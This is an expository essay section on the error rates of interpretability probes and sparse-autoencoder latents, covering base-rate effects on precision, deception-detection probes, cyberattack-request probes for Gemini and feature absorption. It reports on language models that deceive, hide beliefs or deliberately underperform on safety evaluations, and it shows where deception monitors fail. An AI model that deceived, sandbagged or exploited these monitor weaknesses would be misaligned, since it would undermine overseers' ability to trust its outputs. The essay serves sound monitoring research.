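A researcher can easily ask users what a classifier is for, or collect photographs where it operates. The training record is harder to obtain, because companies often keep their data private and release only the final weights. An outsider who accepts a training-based theory may therefore be able to read a direction, edit it and predict its effects, but not know whether it is an error when the direction fires for a cow at night.

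## How often do readings misfire, and what is a reading worth then?

Researchers can measure a probe's error rates without settling what its direction represents if they have examples labelled for whether the feature is present. They run the probe on these examples and record how often it fires when the feature is absent and how often it fails to fire when the feature is present. These two rates alone don't determine how far to trust a particular firing, because that also depends on how common the feature is.

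### When horses are rare

The horse probe from the earlier example fires on 90% of photographs with a horse and 5% of those without one. When horses appeared in 10% of the photographs, a firing meant a horse two times out of three. Now suppose a researcher runs the same probe on 100,000 street photographs, and only 1 in 1,000 shows a horse:

| | Horse | No horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fires | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
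| Probe stays silent | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 firings are hits, so a firing is now correct 1.8% of the time. The probe distinguishes horses from other things as well as before, but there are now 999 photographs without a horse for each one with a horse, and the probe misfires on 5% of those 999, or about 50. It still classifies 95% of the photographs correctly, but a probe that never fired would classify 99.9% correctly.

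For a base rate $p$, a hit rate $t$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of firings that are hits is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

A firing multiplies the odds of a horse by $t/f$, which is 18 whatever the base rate, so it is equally strong evidence when horses are rare. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only about 1 to 55. At the lower base rate, a firing still carries information about horses in Scarantino and Piccinini's sense, because it raises the probability of a horse from 0.1% to 1.8%, but it no longer carries the information that there is *probably* a horse.

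The mutual information between the probe's output and the presence of a horse falls from 0.27 bits to 0.0034 bits. Most of the drop occurs because there is less uncertainty to remove (0.011 bits instead of 0.47), but the probe also removes a smaller share of it, 30% instead of 57%. For half of the probe's firings to be correct at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

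A probe's reading needs correcting too. Suppose the two-neuron horse probe learned from equal numbers of photographs with and without horses, and its readings matched the true probabilities there. To adapt it to the street photographs, a researcher adds the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds of a horse to the old odds, $\ln(1/999) \approx -6.9$, to the weighted sum. For the photograph with a sum of 1.5, this lowers the sum to −5.4 and the reading from 0.82 to 0.0045.

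This correction assumes that the photographs with horses and those without each look like their counterparts in training. In practice the match varies. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes for high-stakes conversations mostly gave readings that were too low, judged against a language model's ratings, and that the readings were much less reliable on some datasets than on others.

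*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a measured example of the base-rate effect, using a detector that was not an activation probe. In two collections where the target made up 100% and 82% of the cases, 100% and 91% of the detector's firings were correct, respectively. In a third collection, where the target made up 10.5% of the cases, precision was 18.3%, and the formula above had predicted 17.7%. The average precision in the first two collections, 95.5%, would have been a very poor estimate for the third.

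### Probes for deception

Many researchers want to use probes to catch language models deceiving people, which is hopefully rare. The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). Its training data, as described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026), pairs each simple factual statement with both an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

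Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. It uses activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false. This should push the probe towards detecting an intention rather than a falsehood.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on quite different material, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, if 1 reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of flagged replies would be deceptive.

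Cooney could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The probe's reading for a reply is an average over the reply's tokens, but the code had set the threshold from the readings on individual tokens, pooled across replies. When Cooney set the threshold from the averages, the hit rate on the role-playing test fell to 73.2%, even though the direction and the activations were the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that thresholds were unstable and that small choices, such as which layer to probe, could change the hit rate a great deal.

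AUC doesn't show this kind of problem because it isn't measured at a particular threshold. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) recommends checking the hit rate at a low false alarm rate, such as 1%, when false alarms do a lot of harm.

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The AUC averaged 0.69. It ranged from 0.98, on a set where the prompts told the model to lie, to 0.37, on one where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. On deliberate underperformance it was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

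The probe often fired on harmless fiction. In another case, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a model departing from what its role requires, in which case it would flag honest answers as deceptive whenever the role calls for a lie. This would also help explain an AUC below 0.5.

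Probes trained separately on each of the ten sets reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on nine of them. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the replies, although each probe may have relied on something peculiar to its own set.

Natarajan and colleagues then varied the training recipe, fitting 2,000 probes in all. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. This conclusion seems premature because the instruction is the only thing that differs between the two classes in training. Its wording would therefore matter most whether the probe detected an intention, obedience or a style of speaking.

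Results from von Klinski and colleagues also count against the intention reading. On Llama 3.3 70B, the original recipe had an AUC of 0.86 in their role-play test when true and false answers followed separate prompts, but 0.44 when they followed the same character prompt. On their compliance test, where complying means giving the wrong answer, its AUC was 0.17.

### Labels that nobody is sure of

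An error rate is reliable only if the labels used to calculate it are reliable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but probably not because of any belief about what they think. Similarly, a language model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be acting on any belief about what those users think. Distinguishing a strategy from a reflex requires checking whether the behaviour changes with the victim's beliefs, as a poker player's bluff would. Few test sets include such a check.

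Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a deception probe has misfired. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which counts as dishonest under MASK's rules. But it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. If a probe doesn't flag the reply to the President, it has either missed a lie or correctly ignored fiction.

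A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, asking a model to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it said it was Qwen, even though a researcher who knew its usual answer would label the statement a lie.

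Some researchers label a model's answers as deceptive or honest based on the reasoning it writes beforehand. If the reasoning mentions a plan to deceive, the label is fairly reliable. But deceptive answers without a written plan get labeled honest, so a probe that only detects written plans will appear to detect deception very well.

Cooney used written reasoning to check 13 models trained to hide something. One set of models was trained to believe the user was female, or male, and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model from this set reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine verb forms. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The models also used the hidden belief in many tasks unlike those in training, so this is better evidence of lying than most test sets offer.

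On these models, Cooney's version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, down from 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Lies still tended to get higher readings than honest answers, but the threshold, which Cooney had set using replies to everyday instructions, no longer separated them. The readings therefore still carried information that the yes-or-no verdicts had almost entirely lost.

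Even factual labels can be doubtful. Cooney examined replies to multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. A wrong answer under pressure counted as a lie if the model had answered correctly elsewhere. A second language model disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Cooney doesn't know how much this affected published results.

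Wrong labels matter most when the feature is rare. Suppose 1% of the replies labelled honest are really lies. A perfect detector would fire on them, so its measured false alarm rate would be 1%. Nobody could use those labels to show that a probe had the 0.09% rate required in the horse example.

Such a low rate also takes many examples to establish. If a probe's actual false alarm rate is $f$, the probability that it raises no alarms on $n$ honest examples is $(1-f)^n$. To rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which takes 59 examples with no false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of probes that monitor AI agents, applies this requirement and finds that one test set has only 23 usable examples. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of 0.09% would take about 3,300.

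Having enough examples does not help if later inputs differ from them. On another test set in the same study, a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced 14 false alarms in 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the chance of so many false alarms would have been less than 1 in 500.

### A million tokens of code

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provide the clearest measurements of how inputs change error rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts. They trained the probes only on fairly short prompts, but some of the test prompts also contained whole code repositories. The long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

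A probe gives a reading at every token, so it needs a rule for combining the readings. The table compares a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt with two probes that first put the activations through a small neural network. One of these two probes uses the highest-scoring tokens, and the other uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

| | Average of all tokens | Highest tokens | Highest ten-token average |
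|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 82.14% | 1.23% |
| False alarms, harmless short questions about security | 11.41% | 6.04% | 6.71% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.69% | 9.51% | 8.58% |
| Misses, long attacks | 99.13% | 0.0% | 3.03% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack because the code tokens outweighed the request tokens in the average. Suppose each token of a 100-token request has a weighted sum of 4 and every other token has −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 1.5 and the probe fires. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same request, the average is −0.999 and the probe doesn't fire.

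Using the highest-scoring tokens fixes this but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of independently causing one, the false alarm rate would be 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a probe with a 1% false alarm rate on short prompts could reach 82% on long ones. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the highest value is a compromise that worked well here.

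The averaging probe's false alarms on harmless short prompts were often about cybersecurity. It fired on 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw, but on only 1% of ordinary prompts. It was probably detecting, in part, the topic rather than a request for help with an attack. The two are hard to tell apart even from the text, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts themselves, wrongly flagged 14% of the same questions.

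A probe's false alarm rate is an average over the harmless inputs someone chose to test. A security company whose customers constantly ask about breaches would see roughly ten times as many false alarms as a general chatbot, even if attacks were equally rare in both.

An activation's position in the text also matters. Dimofte and colleagues probed the written reasoning of the language model GPT-OSS-20B for the next move it would make in a grid world, where guessing among four directions would score 25%. They used a separate tool to find positions where the model was inclined to produce words about direction. A linear probe trained at these positions scored 80% there and 61% at random positions in the same reasoning. The choice of layer mattered much less, since accuracy was almost constant from layer 11 to layer 20. A low reading may therefore mean only that the researcher probed the wrong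 position.

A probe with poor precision can still be useful. If 1 short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the ten-token probe's firings would be correct. But a firing would still make an attack about a hundred times as likely as before, which is a good reason to look more closely. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model that checked only the prompts with intermediate probe readings. When the language model checked 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

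### Latents that stay silent

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's latent by reading texts on which it fires. This tests whether the latent fires only for the feature (its specificity), but not whether it fires whenever the feature is present (its sensitivity), because the sample excludes texts on which it didn't fire. For example, a latent that fires on two hundred texts about horses may fail to fire on thousands of other texts about horses.

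An autoencoder's training can produce such silences even when the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose a layer of two neurons has the activation (1, 0) for an ordinary horse and (1, 1) for a pony, so that the first neuron tracks horses and the second tracks ponies. Two autoencoders with two latents each could represent this:

| | Latent directions | Active for an ordinary horse | Active for a pony |
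|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | First only | Both |
| Absorbed latents | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | First only | Second only |

Both autoencoders reconstruct each activation exactly, because one represents (1, 1) as the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other gives it a direction of its own. But training also rewards having few active latents, so it favours the autoencoder that needs only one for a pony. The "horse" latent then does not activate for ponies, because the "pony" latent already includes what it would have added.

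This is feature absorption, the error that Bloom's team found in latents for first letters and that David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. It arises when one feature always occurs with a broader one. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for mathematics that fails to fire when a latent for algebra does. Reading only the texts on which the mathematics latent fired would not reveal the error, since they would all be about mathematics.

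The miss in the pony example is a measurement error. The network's first neuron is active for both ponies and ordinary horses, so a linear probe on that neuron would detect both.

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without first naming each latent, since a bad name could make a good latent look unreliable. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that made it fire, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also made it fire. The main test used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B.

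Most latents did well, but some with high interpretability scores did not. Of 1,347 such latents, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages written by the language model, and 23 on at most a fifth. The model's writing does not seem to be the cause. When people compared the new passages with a latent's original examples, they rated 79% of those on which it had not fired as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those on which it had.

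Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Absorption would produce a decline like this, because a larger dictionary has room for more narrow latents, but the study did not measure how much of the decline absorption caused.

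These figures probably make the latents look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent autoencoders. The new passages also resemble the old ones rather than covering everything the label describes. If all 15 examples for a "horse" latent were about racing, the latent could get a perfect score by firing on every new racing story, even if it never fired on passages about farm horses.

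An ordinary probe is often the better choice for detecting a known feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary probes with classifiers trained on latents, including in cases where labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. The latent classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. Latents remain useful for finding features that nobody thought to label, but these discoveries need checking because random networks also yield convincing latents.

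### What errors do to a claim about content

A direction can stand for horses even when only 1.8% of its firings are hits. The same direction was right two times out of three when horses were more common. If what it stands for depended on its precision, a network could stop representing horses because someone moved the camera from a stable to a street. An animal's predator detector can likewise stand for predators even though most of its firings are false alarms.

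We can learn more from the pattern of the misfires than from their number. Suppose the 4,995 misfires in the street photographs were scattered evenly over dogs, buses and shop windows. No label broader than "horse" would describe them well, and the natural explanation would be noise in the network or the probe. If most of them were cows at night or statues of horses, the researcher would have to consider a broader label, such as "horse-like outline", or a mistake by the network. Misfires therefore give the researcher reason to question *what* the vehicle stands for, and the tests for the four diagnoses are the way to answer that question.

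Misses can do this too, since a latent that is always silent for ponies may deserve the label "horse other than a pony". More often, though, they cast doubt on whether the researcher has found the whole vehicle. In the absorption example, the network has information about horses whenever there is a pony, but the autoencoder has split that information between two latents. A researcher who switched off the "horse" latent and saw no change in how the network handled ponies might conclude that the network did not recognise them as horses. But the experiment would show only that the edit had missed part of the vehicle.

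For the same reason, a probe's silence is weaker evidence that a feature is absent than its average hit rate suggests. In the street photographs, silence lowers the probability of a horse from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But if the ten horses the probe missed were the only ponies, its hit rate for ponies is zero, and someone looking for a pony would learn nothing from its silence.
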